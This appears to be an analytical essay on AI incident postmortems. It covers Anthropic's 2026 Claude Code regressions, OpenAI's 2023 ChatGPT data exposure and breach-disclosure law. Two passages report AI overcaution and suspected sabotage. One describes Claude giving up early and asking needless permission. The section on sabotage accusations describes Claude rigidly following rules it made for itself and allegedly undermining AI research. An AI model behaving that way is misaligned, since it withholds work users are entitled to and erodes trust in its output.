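Claude can reason in writing before it answers, and an *effort* setting controls how much. More reasoning generally improves the answer but takes longer and uses more tokens. When Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in February, it set the default effort in Claude Code to high. For some users, Claude then thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic lowered the default to medium on 4 March and reversed that change on 7 April after complaints.

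On 26 March engineers released a change meant to make idle sessions quicker and cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, Claude kept losing its earlier reasoning for the rest of the session. They fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. Claude was to write no more than 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April after finding that the limit and other prompt changes had together made Claude worse at coding.

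### The caching fault, turn by turn

A language model has no memory between requests, so Claude Code sends the API the conversation so far with each new user message. This includes Claude's earlier reasoning, which gives it a record of why it made each edit. Reprocessing all that text every time would be slow and expensive, so the API temporarily stores its work in a *cache*. After an hour without activity, the stored work is deleted. The next request is then a *cache miss*, and the API has to reprocess the whole conversation. Anthropic's engineers thought this was a good time to delete old reasoning, since a shorter conversation would cost less to reprocess.

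Suppose a user has five turns with Claude, each producing one block of reasoning, and then goes to lunch for more than an hour.

| Turn | Earlier reasoning Claude should see | Earlier reasoning Claude does see |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (before lunch) | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| 6 (after lunch) | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 and 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 to 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 to 8 | 8 |

At turn 6 the tool deletes the old reasoning, as intended. It should then stop deleting, but every later request still includes an instruction to the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning. By turn 9 Claude can see the edits it made at turn 7 but not its reasons for making them.

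Interrupting Claude made this worse. A message sent while Claude was using a tool started a new turn, and Claude lost its reasoning about the unfinished job. For example, if it had edited only one of three files that a change required, it could forget why the other two mattered. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive, and said its choice of tools was odd.

The fault also used up customers' usage allowances. A cached copy helps only if the new request begins with the same text, and deleting a block of reasoning changes the text from that point on, so every turn could cause another cache miss. In a hypothetical conversation of 100,000 tokens, 1,000 are new, and cached text counts a tenth as much as new text towards the allowance. A normal turn uses 99,000 × 0.1 + 1,000 = 10,900 units. If the API has to process everything again, the turn uses 100,000 units, about nine times as much.

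Real misses could also use a lot of a user's allowance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour and uses a significant part of their allowance on the next message. In a Hacker News thread about the report, a user called Implicated tried this with 950,000 tokens on one of the more expensive subscriptions, and resuming took 5% of the session's allowance. Anthropic says it "believes" that the fault explains the complaints about limits, but it published no measurements.

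### Bugs and choices

Only the caching fault was an ordinary bug, and the change that contained it would have discarded some reasoning even if it had worked. Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting and limited the length of answers, but it misjudged how much users would mind the lower effort and how much damage the length limit would do.

Anthropic made medium effort the new default even though its own tests had shown that it gave "slightly lower intelligence" in exchange for much shorter waits on most tasks. The company knew that this would make some answers worse, which is hard to reconcile with a sentence near the top of the report, "We never intentionally degrade our models".

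Anthropic can say that the model itself didn't change. Claude Code also showed users the new default in a dialog, and they could switch back with a single command. Any default is a compromise, even "high", because higher settings exist. Cherny defended the change on 6 April in another Hacker News thread, *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* (2026), calling medium effort a "sweet spot" between intelligence, speed and cost for most users.

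But customers judge Claude by the answers they get, and most stayed on the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. In the same reply, Cherny wrote that the team tries to avoid changing settings on users' behalf and would ideally have chosen medium from the start. Lowering a default that people already rely on is different from setting a modest one at launch. Anthropic's sentence is true of the model but misleading about the product. In an earlier and broader statement, a September 2025 notice quoted by Willison (2025), the company denied ever intentionally degrading "model quality" because of demand "or other factors". That denial is difficult to reconcile with deliberately trading quality for speed.

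Some users doubted that speed was the real motive. One asked why Anthropic hadn't just fixed the display so that the program didn't look frozen while thinking. Others thought Anthropic wanted to save computing power, which all three changes would probably have done. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Anthropic told Fortune demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. That makes a cost motive plausible, but it doesn't show why the company changed a default in March. In the report's summary, Anthropic explains the caching change as a way to reduce latency, and in the detailed account as a way to reduce users' costs. These reasons are compatible, since a shorter request is faster and is cheaper for both users and Anthropic.

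### Why the tests missed the faults

The tests detected the effect of lower effort, and Anthropic decided it was acceptable. Engineers saw nothing wrong with the other two changes before release.

The caching fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code every day. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and most tests don't include a pause that long. Staff were also using a different version from the public. One internal experiment made the fault harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

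Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case". Willison had eleven of them open when he read the report, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. Other programmers described starting a task, going for coffee and returning more than an hour later. Heavy users who comment on such reports may not be typical, but Anthropic could have reported what share of sessions were idle.

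Anthropic tested the length limit internally for several weeks, and the evaluations it ran showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of tests. In one test, the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both fell by 3%.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. In the earlier example of 500 problems, which is an illustration and not Anthropic's test, a score of 80% had a typical chance error of about 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two versions' scores has a larger typical error, about 2.5 points, because both scores vary by chance. Even if the versions were equally good, the new one would score at least 3 points lower about 12% of the time. With 3,000 problems, the typical error in the difference would be about 1 point, and a 3-point drop would stand out.

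Anthropic didn't name the evaluation, give its size, or say whether 3% meant percentage points. The same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, but if you run enough evaluations, one will probably fall by chance. Removing the limit was still sensible, because an instruction to write less was not worth even a modest risk to code quality.

### Complaints that the report may not explain

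The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had begun editing files without reading them first. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, cases in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day.

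Her data have limits. They come from one team's work, which may itself have changed, and a Hacker News user suggested that running many agents at once had left the team with code too tangled for Claude to maintain. Claude also wrote the analysis. Cherny pointed out that Claude Code had stopped saving the text of its reasoning in local transcripts, which could make Claude appear to have reasoned less than it did.

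However, Laurenzo dated much of the loss of reasoning to late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny's reply mentioned another possible cause, *adaptive thinking*, which Anthropic had introduced on 9 February and in which the model sets how much it reasons at each turn. In a separate reply on Hacker News, Cherny examined transcripts from a user whose sessions were all set to high effort. Claude hadn't reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts, such as the version number of a programming interface. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and said his team was investigating.

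The April report doesn't mention adaptive thinking. Anthropic may have concluded that it was a minor problem, but then it should have told the users whom Cherny had advised to turn adaptive thinking off. None of the three faults was active between 10 April, when Anthropic fixed the caching bug, and 16 April, when it introduced the length limit, so users can also check the report against their logs from that week. If Claude was still performing badly on the updated version, something else was wrong.

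### September's promises and April's

| | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | More sensitive ones, and continuous ones on live systems | A broad set, for each model, whenever the system prompt changes |
| Releases | A check for unexpected characters | Trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence |
| Staff and code review | None | More staff on the public version, and an automated reviewer that sees more of the code |
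| Users' reports | Better tools for investigating them without sacrificing privacy | An account on X and threads on GitHub to explain decisions |

A Hacker News user, data-ottawa, asked why the evaluations promised in September hadn't caught the new faults. One reason is that the 2025 bugs were in the servers and in the code that picks tokens, whereas the 2026 faults were in the harness. Anthropic said it could confirm immediately that its API was unaffected, which may mean the earlier remedies were working where it had applied them. Even a perfect test of the API would have missed an instruction that only Claude Code added. An evaluation that starts a fresh session for every problem would have missed the caching fault too. This may be why an independent tracker of Claude Code, which a Hacker News user cited on 6 April, showed no decline.

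This defence is weaker for the length limit. Anthropic had promised to evaluate "true production systems", and for a subscriber that system is Claude Code, including its prompt. Engineers tested the new prompt for weeks, but their set of evaluations was too narrow, which is close to the weakness Anthropic had admitted in 2025.

Anthropic's promise of better tools for investigating users' reports did cover the harness. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that early complaints had been hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and in April 2026 it gave almost the same explanation. It had started looking into complaints in early March but didn't reverse any of the changes until 7 April. Either the tools weren't ready or they didn't help enough, and Anthropic doesn't say which.

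The new promises address the new faults fairly well. Engineers had written the length limit for Opus 4.7, but Claude Code also applied it to two older models. Anthropic now tells its developers to restrict such changes to the model they are meant for. The user lherron observed that better code review would not have prevented Anthropic from choosing lower effort, but a gradual rollout might have shown that customers disliked it.

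Code review may not be enough for bugs either. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the faulty caching change, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 did not. One success on a known bug is weak evidence of how many bugs the reviewer would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic estimated in June that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that by October Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code, and that Anthropic said nobody kept a complete mental model of the program. The caching bug arose from the interaction of three systems, and someone who understood all three would have had a better chance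 of noticing it.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's public changelog for Claude Code lists changes by date, so customers can compare a week of poor performance with recent releases. They can also see default settings and, with some effort, read the system prompt. One Reddit user claimed that the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. But the phrases he quoted differ from the length limit in the report, so Anthropic may have removed that limit and left other instructions in place.

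The internal promises are harder to verify. Outsiders can't count how many employees use the public version or see which evaluations Anthropic runs before it changes a prompt. In July 2026 Willison noted that the Claude Code team still gave new features to Anthropic employees first. This is a normal way to test features and doesn't break the promise to put "a larger share" of staff on the public version, but it conflicts with the aim of having staff use what the public uses.

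Some evidence suggests that releases elsewhere in the company were more careful. During a two-week effort in August to speed up claude.ai and the desktop app, engineers made more than 3,000 changes. They put risky ones behind switches they could turn off and tried the riskiest on employees first. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) repeats the team's own claim that none of the changes caused an incident or a rollback, but a subtle loss of quality might not yet have counted as an incident.

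Anthropic also handled a later change to the default effort setting better. Opus 5.5, released in September, runs at medium effort by default, whereas Opus 5 ran at high. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* describes a guide in which Anthropic documents the lower default and says the new model at medium matches or beats the old one at high in coding and knowledge work. Customers can test that claim by running both models on their own tasks.

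### Seven weeks without a notice

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's earlier replies than about the faults. Nolan writes that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then said it had made some of the changes for their benefit. Several users said they felt "gaslit". Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, said that people paying a lot for the tool had begun to question the quality of their own work.

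Anthropic rejected the charge that it hadn't been transparent. It had announced the effort change and answered Laurenzo at length. But in his answer of 6 April, Cherny defended the setting that Anthropic abandoned the next day, and he didn't mention the caching bug, which was also affecting customers until engineers fixed it four days later. There is no sign that he was hiding anything. He explained the changes he knew about, and he may not have known about the bug.

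LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that a good postmortem can't make up for silence during an incident. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, praised the report's specific commitments but said developers most needed the company to post status updates and acknowledge that it was investigating, even before it knew the cause. Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains said that without these updates, developers can't tell whether the problem is in their code, their prompt, the model or the tools around it, and may spend days fixing the wrong one.

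Announcing an investigation early has a drawback, because some complaints reflect only chance variation in Claude's answers, and the announcement encourages people to blame Claude for every poor one. Even so, Anthropic had been investigating since early March and could have told customers so without naming a cause. It had done this in September 2025, when it reported degraded quality on its status page before publishing the full postmortem. A short notice would also have prompted more people to send the specific, reproducible examples that Anthropic later credited with helping it find the faults.

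Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers on the day of the report, after offering no compensation in 2025. The value of the reset depended on how much of the week's allowance a customer had used, not on how badly the faults had affected them. Someone who had used 90% got most of a week's allowance back, while someone whose week had just begun got almost nothing. One user complained that his usage had fallen only from 25% to 7%. The reset did nothing for people who had cancelled. lherron asked whether Anthropic would refund those who had paid for extra usage. The report doesn't mention refunds or estimate how many people the faults affected.

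### The accusations of sabotage

In November 2026 some users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who had a contract with Anthropic, said Claude undermined AI research at every stage. Edwin Arbus, who works in communications at Anthropic, denied the accusation. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report, he attributed the complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. He said the same thing happened in Anthropic's own work and with models that had no restrictions on AI research.

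Arbus also admitted that Anthropic had lowered the quality of answers about AI research for the first two days after it released its Fable 5 model in June. He called this a mistake that the company had quickly corrected. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) attributes the lower quality to undisclosed research safeguards, which Anthropic then removed.

Less than two months after writing that it never intentionally degraded its models, Anthropic had done so, though only briefly and for one kind of question. Customers may rely on a deliberately worse answer because, unlike with a refusal, they don't know to look elsewhere. Anthropic could still argue that a safety restriction is different from a cost saving. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, thought the evidence for sabotage was poor, because chatbots tend to apologise when accused even if they have done nothing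 wrong. He also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the forefront of AI.

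## The ChatGPT data exposure of 2023 and the law of breach disclosure

Users lost some of Claude's reasoning because of the caching fault in Claude Code. Three years earlier, a fault involving a different kind of cache had shown some ChatGPT users other people's data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on Monday 20 March 2023 and published an explanation that Friday. The explanation reads much like the company's later outage reports. But the bug had exposed personal data, so OpenAI also had legal duties to report it, and regulators or plaintiffs could use whatever the company wrote.

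### How one user received another's data

In *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, a free library that connects Python programs to Redis. Redis keeps frequently needed data in fast memory, and OpenAI stored user information there so that its servers didn't have to query the main database for every request.

The library keeps a pool of open connections to Redis and lends one to each request. Requests wait in one queue and replies in another, and the library matches them by order. This works only if the server reads every reply. If the server cancels a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply remains on the connection. The library should then have closed the connection, but returned it to the pool instead. Suppose the server uses one such connection for Alice, Bob and Carol in turn.

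| Request | What the server reads | What stays in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's details, then cancelled | Nothing | Alice's details |
| Bob's details | Alice's details | Bob's details |
| Carol's details | Bob's details | Carol's details |

Usually the leftover reply was the wrong type of data for the next request, so the user got an error and had to try again. Sometimes the type matched, and the server accepted Alice's details as a valid answer for Bob. Those cases raised no error, so an alarm that counts errors would have missed them.

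The bug did little harm until 1 AM Pacific time on 20 March, when OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. The company didn't say what the change was. It later added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who asked for it, which would have stopped one user's details from reaching another even with the faulty library. In the first sentence of its write-up, OpenAI accurately blames "a bug in an open-source library", but its own change triggered the bug and its server lacked the check.

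OpenAI also sent the library's maintainers a patch, which helped other companies that used redis-py. The first repair missed some cases. The public CVE catalogue of software flaws describes the first corrected versions as probably incomplete and has a second entry for the remaining problem.

### What OpenAI published and what it left out

Some users saw titles from another active user's chat history. They may also have seen the first message of another user's new conversation if both were active at about the same time. OpenAI later found that the bug might also have exposed payment information belonging to 1.2% of the subscribers to the paid ChatGPT Plus plan who were active between 1 AM and 10 AM. This information consisted of names, email and payment addresses, card types and expiry dates, and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

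Another subscriber could see the data only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or clicking through to "Manage my subscription" during those nine hours. OpenAI therefore believed that the number of people whose data someone had actually seen was "extremely low". It added that both kinds of exposure might have happened before 20 March, though it had confirmed no instances.

OpenAI gave the percentage but not the number of people affected, although it wrote that it had precisely identified them. It also didn't explain how it discovered the problem. Some of this information appeared 19 months later in a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (*Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, 2024). The exposure potentially affected 440 people in Italy. A user reported it at 7:50 AM, nearly seven hours after it began, and it continued for about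 two more hours.

OpenAI called the event an outage and never used the word "breach", although the disclosure mattered more than the outage to a subscriber whose address had gone to a stranger. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, a personal data breach includes accidental disclosure, so it doesn't require an attacker.

### Seventy-two hours, but to which regulator?

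Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company must notify the competent data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the company's response, with approximate numbers where possible. The company can send missing information later, so it doesn't have to finish investigating before the deadline. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the company to tell the people affected without undue delay.

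OpenAI met the deadline but notified the wrong authority. On 23 March it reported the breach to Ireland's regulator, with a count of potentially affected people in each EU country. A company with its main or only EU establishment in Ireland deals mainly with the Irish regulator, under an arrangement called the *one-stop shop*. But OpenAI didn't found its Irish subsidiary until the next day, according to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that later heard its appeal. The Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment only in February 2024.

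OpenAI said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish regulator would share the notice with other authorities. The Garante learned of the breach from the press. It held that a company without an EU establishment must notify the authority of every member state where people are affected. Doing so within three days is a lot to ask of a company that then had fewer than 400 employees, but OpenAI already had the figures for each country and could have sent them to more regulators without much further investigation.

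The Italian case went beyond the bug. On 30 March 2023 the Garante provisionally barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It raised questions about the legal basis for training on personal data, the information given to the public, and the absence of age checks. On 11 April it suspended the order subject to nine conditions, including an information campaign in the Italian media. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million.

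| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| Legal basis, transparency and age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to run the agreed information campaign | €5,680,000 |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the breach | €320,000 |

The breach accounts for about 2% of the total. For this type of violation the GDPR allows a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which for OpenAI was about €19 million. The Garante rated the violation as minor. It gave OpenAI credit for the small number of people affected, the ordinary nature of the data, the quick repair and the notice to Ireland. It fined the company for failing to notify, not for the bug itself. (The closing list of violations cites Article 32, on security, where the reasoning deals with Article 33, apparently by mistake.)

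The decision also shows how a regulator can use a candid notice against a company. OpenAI had emailed everyone who might be affected. In its formal charges, the Garante treated the emails as an admission of high risk, because the law requires such notices only when the risk is high. OpenAI replied that it considered the risk low and had written voluntarily. In its final findings, the Garante described the emails as voluntary and didn't repeat the inference. The final decision gives little support to the idea that it is safer not to write to users, though a company reading only the charges might have drawn that conclusion.

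OpenAI called the total fine "disproportionate" and nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy that year, according to Euronews (2024).

### A ruling that left the question open

The Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. It annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. By then, the Garante had removed the decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

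The Tribunale di Roma decided only which authority had the power to act. The Garante had opened its formal proceedings in January 2024, when it still had the power to do so. Three weeks later Ireland recognised OpenAI's subsidiary. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, had advised in 2019 that if a company sets up in the EU before a final decision, the pending case should move to the new lead authority. The court concluded that the Garante should have sent the file to Ireland.

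The Garante had argued that this advice covered only continuing violations. It said the failure to notify was complete once the 72 hours had passed, so the case could stay in Rome. The court pointed out that the Board had written that the question arises "mainly" with continuing violations, which doesn't exclude others. The date of the final decision is also a simpler test than the Garante's, which the court said would require authorities to settle the nature of a violation, which is part of the merits, before they knew who was entitled to judge it.

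*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis published on the European Law Blog, finds this reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap around the launch of new AI services. The concern is reasonable, because a company can launch from outside the EU, come under investigation, and then move the case to another authority by opening an office in that authority's country. Whether the company avoids enforcement then depends on how the new authority handles the case.

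The court decided the case on competence, so it didn't consider OpenAI's separate argument about Article 33. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) describes the result as a procedural defeat for the Garante that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. But the court didn't rule on whether notifying Ireland had been enough, so that question remains open for anyone writing a breach notice.

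The rule may also become less strict. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to regulators only when the risk is high. If OpenAI was right that the risk in March 2023 was low, it would not have had to notify anyone under the proposal.

### Investors, subscribers and the right to sue

The best-known American deadline protects investors. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023, a company must publicly report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. An incident is *material* if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four days begin when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

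Suppose a company discovers an intrusion on Monday the 1st and decides on Friday the 12th that it is material. It has until Thursday the 18th to tell investors. If the intrusion exposed Europeans' personal data, the 72-hour notice would have been due on the 4th.

The SEC's rule binds companies that file reports with the agency, mainly those with publicly traded shares. When the exposure happened in 2023, OpenAI was privately held and the rule didn't yet exist. A listed company such as Microsoft might not have had to report a similar bug either, since misdirected billing details for a small share of subscribers would hardly affect its share price. When the rule applies, the company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but it may withhold technical details that would hamper its response. Investors need to know how much an intrusion might cost, which requires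 much less explanation than an engineer would want.

Every US state also has its own breach notification law. These laws usually cover names combined with sensitive information, such as a Social Security number or full payment card number. The last four digits of a card number often don't qualify, which is one reason a company might state exactly which digits were exposed.

Customers can also sue, but in federal court they have to show concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages for inaccurate files only to the 1,853 people whose files had gone to other businesses. After that ruling, it matters in a data breach suit whether anyone saw the data. OpenAI's statement that very few people's details had reached someone else was useful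 to worried subscribers, and it would also have helped the company's lawyers defend against such suits.

### Capital One and the forensic report

A company that expects a lawsuit may try to keep its own investigation confidential. US law offers two main protections, often grouped together as legal privilege. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The *work-product doctrine* covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. Neither makes the underlying facts secret. An engineer who told a lawyer when a fault began can keep that conversation private, but still has to give the time if the other side asks for it.

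The American bank Capital One tried to use the second protection after an intruder took data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada in 2019. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the security company Mandiant agreed to investigate under the lawyers' direction and report to them. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report.

In May 2020 John Anderson, a magistrate judge in Virginia, ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on the breach. His test was whether the bank would have commissioned a substantially similar report even without the prospect of litigation. Capital One had already signed an agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services in January 2019, before the breach, and had classed the cost as "business critical" rather than legal. The later agreement mainly changed who received the work. Capital One had also shared the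 report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. A district judge upheld the order the following month.

The ruling against Capital One is reasonable, because companies need to find out how an intruder got in whether or not anyone sues, and they shouldn't be able to hide ordinary safety work by sending it through a law firm. But the facts that hurt the bank's case were also signs of a good investigation. It had an investigator ready before the breach, and many people read the findings.

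A company can strengthen its claim to confidentiality by running two investigations, one for engineers and one for lawyers. The retailer Target did this after its 2013 breach and persuaded a court in 2015 to protect most of the lawyers' material. Running two investigations is expensive, though, and a court may look closely at whether they were really separate. A company can keep a damaging report from plaintiffs more cheaply by not writing one.

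### What investigators stop writing down

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to cyberattacks, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. Lawyers now often coordinate the whole response, largely because companies hope this will keep the findings out of court.

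The interviews showed that lawyers changed how investigations were run. Some told forensic firms not to recommend improvements to the client's defences, since recommendations can look like a list of earlier failures. Some limited direct contact between investigators and the client's staff, or chose a firm that didn't know the client's systems, so that the work wouldn't look like part of an existing contract. They also restricted who inside the company could read the findings, and in many cases asked for no written report.

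Almost all of these measures conflict with Google's guidance on postmortems. If investigators give their conclusions to a lawyer by phone, the people who have to repair the system may get only a summary, and an engineer who joins two years later may get nothing.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods also found that lawyers withheld information from insurers. An insurer that knew how each attack succeeded could compare the hundreds of claims it handles, much as NASA can compare reports from different airlines, and learn which security measures reduce losses.

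Interviews are a good way to learn about decisions that leave no written record, but they can't show how common each practice is. This study also didn't measure whether companies that limited their reports suffered more attacks later, and investigators may blame lawyers for restrictions the client wanted. Still, the findings match the incentives Capital One created, and several of the practices would impede repairs even if fairly uncommon.

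The three researchers propose protecting the confidentiality of material from an incident response, whether or not a lawyer directed the response, and in return requiring companies to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. Companies would no longer have to put a lawyer in charge of an engineering problem to keep its analysis confidential. The bargain resembles the one behind NASA's aviation reporting system.

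### Repairs and admissions in court

A published postmortem is no longer confidential, so the main question is how a court may use it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff can't use a repair that would have made an earlier injury less likely to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that it would be taken as an admission of fault. The plaintiff may still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

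Federal Rule of Evidence 407 protects an analysis of an accident much less than a repair made after it. Several federal appeals courts have held that an investigation after an accident isn't a repair, even if it leads to one. Under Rule 801(d)(2), the ban on hearsay doesn't stop a plaintiff from using the opposing party's own statements against it. Those include an employee's statements about matters within their job, so the rule can cover an engineer's Slack message as well as a company's blog post.

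Two sentences from OpenAI's March report show the difference. The company wrote that it had added redundant checks on cached data. In a federal negligence case, Rule 407 would generally bar that evidence as proof of fault. OpenAI also wrote that it had "inadvertently introduced a change" to its server that made the bug more likely to appear. A plaintiff could offer that sentence as OpenAI's own statement, subject to the usual rules on relevance and unfair prejudice.

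State rules can differ. California also excludes later repairs as evidence of negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the exclusion doesn't apply to strict product liability claims, which require proof of a defect but not of carelessness. The Raine family's suit over GPT-4o, in California's state courts, includes such claims. OpenAI's decision to add sycophancy tests may therefore be easier to use as evidence there than in a federal court. The hearsay rules would not keep OpenAI's statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" out of either court.

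This partly explains why a lawyer might worry more about a postmortem's causes than its action items. Action items also carry legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise about security or privacy as deceptive. Companies often leave out dates and owners, and a promise like "we will improve our testing" is much harder to break than "we will add this test by 1 June".

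### Is candour legally dangerous?

Lawyers are right that plaintiffs will use candid statements. Three lawsuits over GPT-4o quote OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update, and the Garante briefly interpreted OpenAI's emails to users as an admission. But a plaintiff who can't quote a postmortem can still demand logs and internal messages, and question engineers under oath. The risk of publishing should therefore be judged by the harm it adds beyond what would have come out anyway.

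Hiding an incident can be a crime. In October 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, formerly Uber's chief security officer, of obstructing an FTC inquiry by concealing a 2016 breach that exposed data on 57 million passengers and drivers. Companies have also been penalized for playing incidents down. In October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies over misleading descriptions of intrusions. Unisys paid $4 million. According to the SEC, it had described the risk of an intrusion as hypothetical even though it knew of two.

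Medicine offers a closer test of whether disclosure leads to lawsuits, because hospitals have disclosed errors and counted the lawsuits. In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, Kachalia and colleagues (2010) studied the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had begun telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, and other changes may have contributed, but it gives no sign that disclosure caused a surge in lawsuits.

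Apologies alone have had less encouraging results. In *Sorry Is Never Enough*, McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) examined state laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. The laws didn't generally reduce malpractice risk, and doctors who rarely operated became more likely to face a lawsuit. One explanation is that some patients learn of an error only through the apology. Michigan's hospitals also offered money, whereas a company usually offers only an explanation and an apology in its public write-up.

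Software companies have no comparable figures. We can count the complaints that quote a postmortem, but we can't count the customers who decided not to sue because a company explained what happened. On the available evidence, candour creates some legal risk, especially when many people have been badly hurt, but concealing a breach that the company must report is riskier. Fear of litigation is a weak reason to publish a vague account of an outage or a drop in quality that injured nobody.

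Companies still have good reasons to word disclosures carefully. Early findings are often wrong, and OpenAI discovered the exposed payment details only on "deeper investigation". Describing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, too much detail about victims can expose them again, and investors may act on a statement that later proves false. None of these reasons requires a company to be vague about what it has established. OpenAI was clear when it wrote that earlier exposure was possible but unconfirmed. It was less clear about the number of people affected, although it could have published a total without creating any of these risks.

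### The forum intrusion and the Mixpanel notice

Weeks after publishing its March report, OpenAI decided not to disclose a different incident. In early 2023 a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems and taken details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technologies, but hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Cade Metz revealed the incident more than a year later in the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024).

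Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but didn't tell the public or the FBI. According to Metz's sources, they reasoned that the hacker hadn't taken any information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security. That second reason depends on attribution, a difficult judgement that outsiders had no chance to examine. (Anthropic's espionage report of 2025 raises the same difficulty.)

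Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later sent the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024, saying he had leaked information, and he called the firing politically motivated. The company denied firing him over his security concerns, and said it had dealt with the intrusion and told the board about it before he joined.

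If the executives were right about what the hacker took, OpenAI probably had no legal duty to publish. Breach laws protect people whose data gets out, and the SEC's rule protects investors in companies that report to the SEC. Neither was designed for the theft of research discussions from a private AI company. (The section on deadlines and duties to report AI incidents covers newer laws specific to AI.) There were security reasons to keep some details private, but OpenAI could have left those out and published a short notice to let governments and other developers know that someone had broken in.

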